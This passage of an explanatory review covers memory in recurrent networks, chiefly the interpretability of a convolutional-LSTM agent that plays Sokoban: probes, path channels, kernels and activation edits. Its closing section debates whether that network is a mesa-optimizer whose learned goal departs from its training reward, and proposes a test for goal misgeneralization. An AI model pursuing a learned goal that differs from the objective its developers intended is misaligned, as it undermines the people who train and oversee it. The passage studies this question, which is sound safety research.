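The loss was sometimes larger when one controller had to work across many versions of a task. On a set of 7,056 obstacle-avoidance tasks, the gap between the neural policy and the controller widened as the policy improved. Replacing SIG's discrete nodes with an ordinary continuous GRU memory closed the gap, so the limit on memory caused the gap.

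### Where the machine and the network part ways

The model checker's guarantee covers the extracted controller and the model of the task, not the original network. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) examines what it takes for a proof about a machine to hold for a network as well. Small recurrent networks were trained, without reward, to copy an expert that does arithmetic on a grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The machines were extracted from networks without gates, although GRUs also learned the binary tasks.

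Papazov and colleagues proved that the extracted machines implement the expert's algorithm for inputs of any length. The proof also applies to a network if its hidden state is always within ε of the machine's code and the best action's score exceeds every other by more than ε + 2ρ, where ρ is the largest rounding error in a score. They supported such assumptions with tests but did not prove them.

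The gates affect whether a policy could meet such a condition. A latch corrects small errors at every step, so its error stays bounded however long the episode lasts. The one-unit GRU that solves the T-maze leaks, so after 1,000 corridor steps its value is about 0.001 and it turns correctly about 50% of the time. A bottleneck inserted into the same GRU would restore the value at every step, so the extracted machine would still turn correctly. The GRU and the machine agree in corridors of 50 steps, so tests at only that length would not reveal the difference.

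Agreement on recorded runs can mislead in other ways too. Papazov and colleagues built a 14-state machine that copies the 11-state expert's binary addition on every input up to the training length but stops too early on longer ones. They also proved that, for agents with an unlimited grid to write on, no algorithm can compute a test length that guarantees agreement on all inputs.

Continuous quantities can also make a policy hard to convert, though a graded belief sometimes needs only a few states. In the Tiger problem with a stationary tiger, an agent that opens a door once it is 90% sure needs only three Mealy nodes: undecided, one more "left" than "right", and the reverse. Steering is harder because the best action changes smoothly with the stored value. Storing a number between −1 and 1 to within 0.01 takes 100 states, and storing three such numbers takes a million.

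A finite-state machine also doesn't show how the gates produce its states. A leaking unit and a latch can both give the same five-row T-maze table, as can an LSTM that exposes the cue throughout the corridor and one that opens its output gate only at the junction. But the table labels every step with a transition, so an experimenter could compare a unit's gates between transitions in any task, not just between cues and corridors in a maze.

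The autoencoder also makes an intervention possible. Decoding the code for Walk-S gives a full hidden state, and writing that state into a GRU that is in Walk-N should make the agent turn south. None of these extraction studies reports gate values for each transition or tries this swap.

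## How a network that plays Sokoban stores and builds its plans in LSTM memory

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A single level with 30 open squares allows more than 700,000 arrangements of four boxes and a player, too many to explain a policy with a table of states. Researchers have instead explained a Sokoban policy by finding the parts of its LSTM memory that hold future moves and the weights that write them there. All the networks in this section learned from reward.

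The levels are 10 × 10 grids with a wall around the edge, four boxes and four targets. The agent moves up, down, left or right, and moving into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond is free. The agent cannot pull boxes, so a single wrong push, such as into a corner, can make the level unsolvable. The agent earns a reward of 10 for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target. It loses 1 for taking a box off a target and a small amount for every step.

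In Sokoban, the agent sees the whole board at every step, so the best move never depends on earlier observations. Memory can still help because planning takes a lot of computation, and a network that stores a half-finished plan can keep working on it at the next step. The memory therefore mostly holds something the network has computed, whereas in the T-maze it holds something the agent saw.

### Three LSTM layers that run three times per move

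In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). They wanted to know whether reward alone could produce planning in a network with no built-in model of the game or search procedure.

A convolutional LSTM, or ConvLSTM, replaces the matrix products in an LSTM with convolutions. Its hidden state has 32 values for each square of the board, which form 32 maps called channels. It updates each value using the 3 × 3 block of squares around it, with the same weights, called kernels, at every square.

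DRC(D, N) has D of these layers and runs the whole stack N times, called ticks, before each move. DRC(3,3) therefore applies nine layers in sequence per move. Every layer receives the encoded board at every tick, and the top layer's output returns to the bottom layer at the next tick. Each layer also receives a summary of its previous output over the whole board, because a 3 × 3 kernel moves information only one square at a time. After the last tick, a small readout network turns the top layer's hidden state into action probabilities and a value estimate.

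The most detailed account of this network comes from Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They write each layer's update as

$$i = \tanh(a_i), \quad j = \sigma(a_j), \quad f = \sigma(a_f), \quad o = \tanh(a_o)$$
$$c_{\text{new}} = f \odot c_{\text{old}} + i \odot j, \qquad h = o \odot \tanh(c_{\text{new}})$$

Each a is the sum of a bias and three convolutions, applied to the encoded board, the hidden state of the layer below, and the layer's own previous hidden state. The letters do not match those in the standard LSTM cell. Taufeeque and colleagues call all four vectors gates, but only j and f stay between 0 and 1.

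| Their name | Role in a standard LSTM | Range |
|---|---|---|
| i | candidate value | −1 to 1 |
| j | input gate | 0 to 1 |
| f | forget gate | 0 to 1 |
| o | output gate | −1 to 1 (0 to 1 in a standard cell) |

Guez and colleagues' published equations have a sigmoid output gate. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) use a tanh instead and call this choice nonstandard in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They trained the network that the 2025 study analyzes. With a tanh, the output gate can reverse the sign of a cell value as well as scale it. Suppose the old cell value is 0, i is −0.8, j is 0.9 and o is −0.8. The new cell value is −0.72, its tanh is about −0.62, and the hidden state is about +0.49. With a sigmoid output gate, a negative cell value can only give a negative hidden state.

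Taufeeque and colleagues tested which parts matter by replacing each one with its average value at the first tick of every move. Doing this to i, j, o or h left the network unable to solve any level. Doing it to the cell state cut the solve rate by 21%, and doing it to the forget gate cut it by 3%. Most of the information that passes from one move to the next therefore travels in the hidden state, through the kernels, and not in a cell that the forget gate protects. The hand-built LSTM cell for the Endless T-Maze works the opposite way, since it has no recurrent weights and depends entirely on its forget gate. (An averaged forget gate still forgets at a typical rate, so the test shows only that its variation from case to case matters little.)

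Consistent with this, Guez and colleagues had earlier found that the network needed some gating but not a separate cell state. When they replaced the ConvLSTM with a simpler cell that has one gate and no cell state, the network performed almost as well with half as many parameters. A version with no gates was unstable, and its results varied widely between runs.

### Signs of planning in behaviour

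Guez and colleagues tested whether their networks could handle new situations, learn from little data and do better with more time to think, as they would expect of a planner. After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set. A memoryless residual network (ResNet) with about 26 times as many parameters solved 96%. An ordinary LSTM with three layers and three ticks, whose memory has no map-like layout, solved 74%. When networks trained on levels with four boxes had to solve levels with seven, DRC(3,3) lost 3.5% of its performance and the smaller DRC(1,1) lost 18.5%.

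To test thinking time, they made the agent's first few actions do nothing, so the network could keep computing on an unchanged board. They used "medium" levels, which a small DRC had failed to solve in ten attempts when its memory was reset at every move. The extra time raised the share of levels solved by about 5%, but the ordinary LSTM did not improve.

In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found that six such thinking steps raised the solve rate on medium levels from 76.6% to 81.3%. With the extra steps, the network solved 6.9% of levels that it otherwise failed, but failed 2.2% that it otherwise solved. On the levels it solved only with the extra steps, the network without them put its first box on a target about four steps too early. The extra steps seem mostly to prevent hasty pushes that cannot be undone.

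The agent also gains time to plan by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, usually in the first five steps, even though each step lowers its reward. Making it take six thinking steps before its first move removed about 75% of these early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then followed its original route for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

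They also retrained the network with an extra action that does nothing and carries a smaller penalty than a move. The smaller the penalty, the more often the agent used this action, while the total number of steps spent circling or standing still stayed about the same. One would expect this if the agent circles to gain computing time, though some circles may still be accidents.

### What probes found in the memory

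Heuristics that settle slowly could also produce better results with more time, so researchers looked inside the network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained their own DRC(3,3) and probed its cell state for the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Each answer could be one of the four directions or "never". They took the labels from what the agent went on to do.

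A 160-parameter linear probe given only the 32 cell values at one square far outperformed a probe given the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the first probe's input helped little, so the network stores a square's part of the plan at that square.

Bush and colleagues also tried using probes to predict the action the agent would take one to ten steps later. These probes received the whole cell state and had 10,240 parameters, but did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The memory is therefore laid out as a map of what will happen on each square, not as a list of what will happen at each step.

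The map improves while the network computes. Over five thinking steps (15 ticks), the probes' predictions became steadily more accurate. In example levels, planned box routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. In one level, the network first planned to push a box into a corridor, where it would have blocked the way to another box. Over the next few ticks, the network switched to a longer route that avoided this. Bush and colleagues designed these levels by hand to make the plans easy to see, so they show what the network can do but not how often it does so.

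They then built levels with a short and a long route, either for the agent or for a box, and edited the cell state. They added the probe's vector for "never" at squares on the short route and, at the first square of the long route, the vector for the direction that leads along it. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route.

| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
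| Agent's route, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The 200 levels of each kind were rotations and reflections of 25 designs, and the random vectors' success varied widely. Still, the gap is large in most comparisons.

A large enough addition to the cell state can pass through the forget gate into the hidden state, even in a network like the one in the 2025 study, which makes limited use of its old cell values. A successful edit therefore does not show that the network normally uses the cell state to carry its plan.

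In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues used similar probes on much harder levels, from a set that a trained DRC(3,3) had failed to solve. Each probe received the hidden and cell values of all three layers at one square, 192 numbers in total. The box probe had an F1 score of 86.4% and the agent probe 72.3%. F1 combines the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The box probe could predict more than 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

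The box probe's results also supported the paper's explanation of the circling. The decoded plan was worse at the start of a circle than at matching moments in other episodes (an F1 of 51% against 68%), and it improved about 60% faster per step during the circles.

Their edit makes the smallest change to the activations h that raises the probe's output for the wanted direction to a set value α:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)$$

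Here p is the probe's weight vector. If p = (3, 4), h = (1, 1) and α = 30, the probe's output is 7 and the edit adds 23 × (0.12, 0.16). The new activations are (3.76, 4.68), and the output is 30.

Editing with the box probe changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases, compared with 7.1% for the agent probe. In many of the box probe's failures, the requested push would have trapped a box, so Taufeeque and colleagues also counted how often at least one of the three alternative directions worked. This happened in 82.5% of cases with the box probe and 20.7% with the agent probe. Some of the failures may have occurred because they edited only one square at a time, which left the rest of the stored plan contradicting the change.

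### Single channels that hold future moves

A probe combines many activations and may give weight to some that only correlate with the plan. In their 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels of the hidden state individually, 32 in each layer, and found that single channels represent the plan. When a "box-right" channel is active at a square, the agent will push a box right from that square. Some channels use negative values to indicate a planned move, and most channels' activation maps are offset by about one square from the true position.

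| Group | What the channels represent | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | the direction of a future push from each square | 20 |
| Agent movement | the direction of a future step from each square | 10 |
| Combined path | two or more of these directions together | 29 |
| Grid next action | the next move, at the agent's own square | 4 |
| Pooled next action | the next move, across the whole board | 4 |
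| Entity | mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label | no clear pattern | 21 |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. These include short-term channels, which predict moves up to about ten steps ahead, and long-term channels, which predict moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead.

To test whether the path channels carry the plan from one move to the next, Taufeeque and colleagues set the channels' previous values to zero and let the network recompute them from the current board. This cut the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Since there are 59 path channels, they also zeroed a random 37 of them to match the group sizes, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

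These falls are relative, since a network that solves nothing counts as a fall of 100%. The network normally solves 76.6% of medium levels and would still solve about 32% without its stored paths. It can rebuild part of a plan within the nine layers of a single move. The ResNet in the same study has no memory and solves 59.4% of medium levels, so these levels do not strictly require memory, but the DRC learned with memory and depends on it.

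The edits to single channels used 10,000 recorded moves. Each edit was meant to make the agent take a different action from the one the network had chosen.

| What Taufeeque and colleagues edited | Moves redirected |
|---|---|
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% ± 2.1 |
| Box probe, 2024 study | 82.5% ± 2.5 |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% ± 2.1 |
| Agent probe, 2024 study | 20.7% ± 0.7 |
| Box- and agent-movement channels | 88.1% ± 1.9 |
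| Grid next-action channels | 98.9% ± 0.4 |
| Pooled next-action channels | 99.7% ± 0.2 |

For boxes, the single channels did only slightly better than the probe. The margins of error overlap, and the two studies may have used levels of different difficulty. For the agent's movements, the single channels did far better than the probe. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to moves in which the agent pushes a box, which they did not filter out even though the agent-movement channels matter only when the agent is not pushing one. The next-action channels are just before the readout, so their near-perfect scores confirm the labels but show little about planning.

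### How the kernels build a plan

Since single channels hold the plan, the kernels between them show how the network writes it. The process starts with the picture of the board, which passes through an encoder with two convolutional layers. These layers have no nonlinearity between them, so Taufeeque and colleagues could combine them with an output-gate kernel to get one 9 × 9 kernel from the picture to the gate. For the box-movement channels, these combined kernels activate a few squares next to the boxes, the agent and the targets, where possible paths start or end.

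Other kernels then extend these fragments. One linear extension kernel copies activity in the box-right channel one square to the right, and another copies it one square to the left, so a path can grow forward from a box and backward from a target. In a straight corridor where a box needs six pushes, the fragments at the two ends meet after two extensions, while a path growing only from the box would need five. Turn kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, such as from box-right to box-down. They are weaker than the linear kernels, so a path turns mainly when it can no longer go straight.

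The same kernels can also erase a path. A simplified rule for a box-right channel illustrates this:

$$a'_x = a_x + a_{x+1}, \quad \text{limited to the range } -1 \text{ to } 1$$

Suppose squares 1 to 5 lie in a row and square 5 has a fixed value. If square 5 is +1 because a path from the target has reached it, and the other squares start at 0, the row fills from right to left in four updates. If squares 1 to 4 instead start with a path, with values of 1, and square 5 is a wall with a value of −1, the negative value spreads backward along the row. Square 4 reaches −1 after two updates, and the whole path is negative after eight.

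In the real network, negative values arise where a path cannot go, such as at walls, and similar negative contributions stop paths from continuing past a target. In a 20 × 20 level that Taufeeque and colleagues examined, the path growing back from the target went straight up at a junction, turned right at a wall and then hit another wall. There the output gate became strongly negative, and the negative value spread back along the path until an alternative route from the junction became active. When they forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network kept a plan that went through the wall.

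They repeated this test on 512 levels, at moments when a path square had lost more than half its activation in one step after a neighbouring square turned negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. They expected a lower figure for the short-term channels, because negative values there also help the network choose between directions.

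At each square, the short-term channels for different directions compete. They have negative weights to one another and positive weights to themselves, so the strongest direction suppresses the rest. In a level with two equally good routes, down then right or right then down, both were active at first, but one took over within two steps. When Taufeeque and colleagues set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active. The self-connections are stronger for down than for right, which breaks ties.

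A positive self-weight also makes a latch possible in a single GRU unit. In the Sokoban network, a channel's positive weight to itself could help explain how a path stays in the hidden state when the cell state contributes little, although the study did not include a search for fixed points.

The competition was fully in place after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps (less than 1%). The weights kept growing after that, but their pattern stayed the same.

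### Two plans for the same square

A map that keeps only the winning direction for each square fails when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. The long-term channels are not part of this competition between directions, so they can hold the later move while a short-term channel holds the earlier one. Taufeeque and colleagues traced how the later move passes from the long-term to the short-term channels at squares where the agent first pushes one box right and later pushes another down.

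1. Before the first push, the short-term box-right channel is active at the square, and a long-term box-down channel holds the later move.
2. The box-right channel has a strong negative weight to the j-gate of the short-term box-down channel. That gate stays nearly shut, so the later move has almost no effect on the short-term channel.
3. The agent pushes the first box to the right, and the box-right channel falls silent at that square.
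4. The j-gate rises, and the signal from the long-term channel, which was already reaching the output gate, activates the short-term box-down channel.

Suppose the input to the j-gate is 2 − 6r, where r is the activity of the box-right channel, and i and o are both 0.9. When r = 1, j is 0.018 and the hidden value is about 0.015. When r = 0, j is 0.88 and the hidden value is about 0.59. In standard terms, j is an input gate that blocks a write until another part of the memory has been cleared.

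The evidence for this mechanism is each channel's average contribution to each gate, measured for one pair of directions. After the first move, the long-term channels behaved as expected for down, left and right, but not for up.

### From the plan to the next move

The readout uses only one entry in the map, the direction at the agent's current square. The box-movement channels first pass their paths to the agent-movement channels, shifted by one square because the agent must stand above a box to push it down. Extension kernels within the agent-movement channels then add the path from the agent to the box.

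The grid next-action channels then pick out the move at the agent's square. Taufeeque and colleagues found the forget gate important only at this step. The gate opens at that square, so the cell accumulates the signal from tick to tick, while the agent-movement channels for the other directions lower the gate's value. Pooling spreads the result over the whole board in the pooled next-action channels, and the readout turns it into an action.

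After the move, the agent and perhaps a box appear on new squares. Kernels that respond to these positions add a contribution opposite in sign to the plan, which deletes the step the agent has just taken.

### Larger boards and other training runs

If this account is right, changing the kernels should change how far the network can plan. The readout accepts only 10 × 10 boards, so on larger ones Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a small probe that had agreed with it on 77.9% of moves. With its original kernels, the network solved zig-zag levels up to 15 × 15 but no larger, because paths faded after 10 to 15 squares. For example, if each extension kept 85% of the signal, only 9% would be left after 15 squares. Multiplying the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.2 would raise 85% to 102%, so the signal would no longer fade.

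With that factor, the network solved zig-zag levels of up to 25 × 25 and a 40 × 40 version of the level with the dead end. The paper's main text gives the factor for the 40 × 40 level as 1.4, but its appendix gives 1.2 and shows 1.4 failing at that size. At 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop and other activations changed chaotically from step to step. This resembles the finding by Can and colleagues that strong recurrent weights can produce chaotic activity in random gated networks.

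To test whether the account holds beyond one network, Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more from different random starting weights. They automatically labelled a channel if it separated squares where a given move would happen from squares where it would not, with an AUC above 0.95 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The new networks had 21 to 28 box-movement channels and 6 to 8 agent-movement channels, including 2 to 5 long-term ones. All four had extension kernels, and most of the networks showed the competition pattern.

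This replication compares channels and weights but does not repeat the ablations or the edits. The counts also depend on how the channels are labeled. For the original network, the same comparison lists 31 box-movement and 7 agent-movement channels, while the grouping by hand has 20 and 10.

### What the account leaves out

Taufeeque and colleagues describe their work as a partial reverse-engineering of the network. Removing the stored state of all 37 non-path channels, which include the 21 unlabelled ones, reduced performance by only 10.5%, so the unlabelled channels matter little for storing the plan. But they are not clearly different in kind from some of the labelled channels. A linear model given the positions of objects and the agent's future moves predicted the unlabelled channels' activity with a correlation of 40%, compared with 48% for the combined-path channels and 66% for the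 box-movement channels.

The clean extension patterns are averages over many kernels. Many individual kernels show the pattern, but most show a shifted or slightly larger version of it. The averages also combine the kernels for i, j, f and o, so the study does not show which gate is responsible, except in a few traced cases such as the handover and the dead end.

Parts of the behaviour remain unexplained. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, and Taufeeque and colleagues cannot say how or when the network switches between boxes. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can change which plan the network chooses, regardless of which plan is better. The 2024 study also describes a rare failure in which the agent repeatedly replaces one box on a target with another, then swaps them back.

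The DRC also suits this game unusually well, because its memory has the same layout as the board. Taufeeque and colleagues caution that other architectures and games may lead to different algorithms. But Bush and colleagues decoded similar plans from a ResNet, which has no recurrence and improved its plan from layer to layer instead of from tick to tick. They also report preliminary signs of planning in a DRC that plays a simplified Pac-Man. The ResNet result shows that gated memory is not necessary for a plan of this kind, but gated memory allows a network to keep a plan and improve it over several moves, which the ResNet cannot do.

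### Whether the network is a mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues also claim that the network is a mesa-optimizer, by which they mean an AI that has learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning. The term comes from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. The concept matters for AI safety because a network's learned goal could differ from the reward used to train it.

They argue that the network plans internally by extending paths, pruning bad ones and selecting among the rest. They also argue that it has a learned value function, because the strength of a path channel at a square acts like an estimate of how good the channel's move would be there. This value differs from the training reward, which includes a penalty of 0.1 for each step, because the channel's strength is not lower on longer paths.

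They demonstrated the difference in a level where a box could reach its target by a route of 13 squares or one of 7. When they set the starting hidden state by hand so that both routes were two squares short of complete, the agent took the longer one. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one was two squares short, the agent took the shorter one. In ordinary play the agent usually takes short routes, because routes grow by one square per convolution and short ones are usually completed first.

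A sceptic can start from the same group's 2024 study, which defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. It concluded, with low confidence, that DRC(3,3) does not do this, partly because probes found no representation of each plan's value. The 2025 study adds a mechanism for selecting between paths, but that mechanism compares signal strength, which depends on which path joins up first and on quirks of the weights, such as the advantage of down over right. A flood-fill algorithm also finds routes by spreading activity across a grid, and few people would say that it pursues a goal.

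Taufeeque and colleagues could reply that the network does respond to consequences, because a path that runs into a wall loses strength and another replaces it. That may be enough to make the network a mesa-optimizer by their definition. The disagreement is about whether a mesa-optimizer needs an objective separate from the procedure that pursues it, so that the same procedure could pursue a different objective. Nobody has found such an objective in this network.

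The evidence that the network's goal departs from the reward is also weak. Taufeeque and colleagues call the difference benign, and they found it in a test that started from a memory state they had constructed. The network also has the usual value output, which estimates future reward, and they suggest that this output counts the active squares in the path channels. If so, the network has access to path length, even though path length doesn't affect the competition between paths.

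A stronger test would be to train an agent on levels in which every target sits next to a wall, and then move the targets into the open. If backward paths still grew from squares next to walls, the plan would serve a goal other than the one the reward specified.
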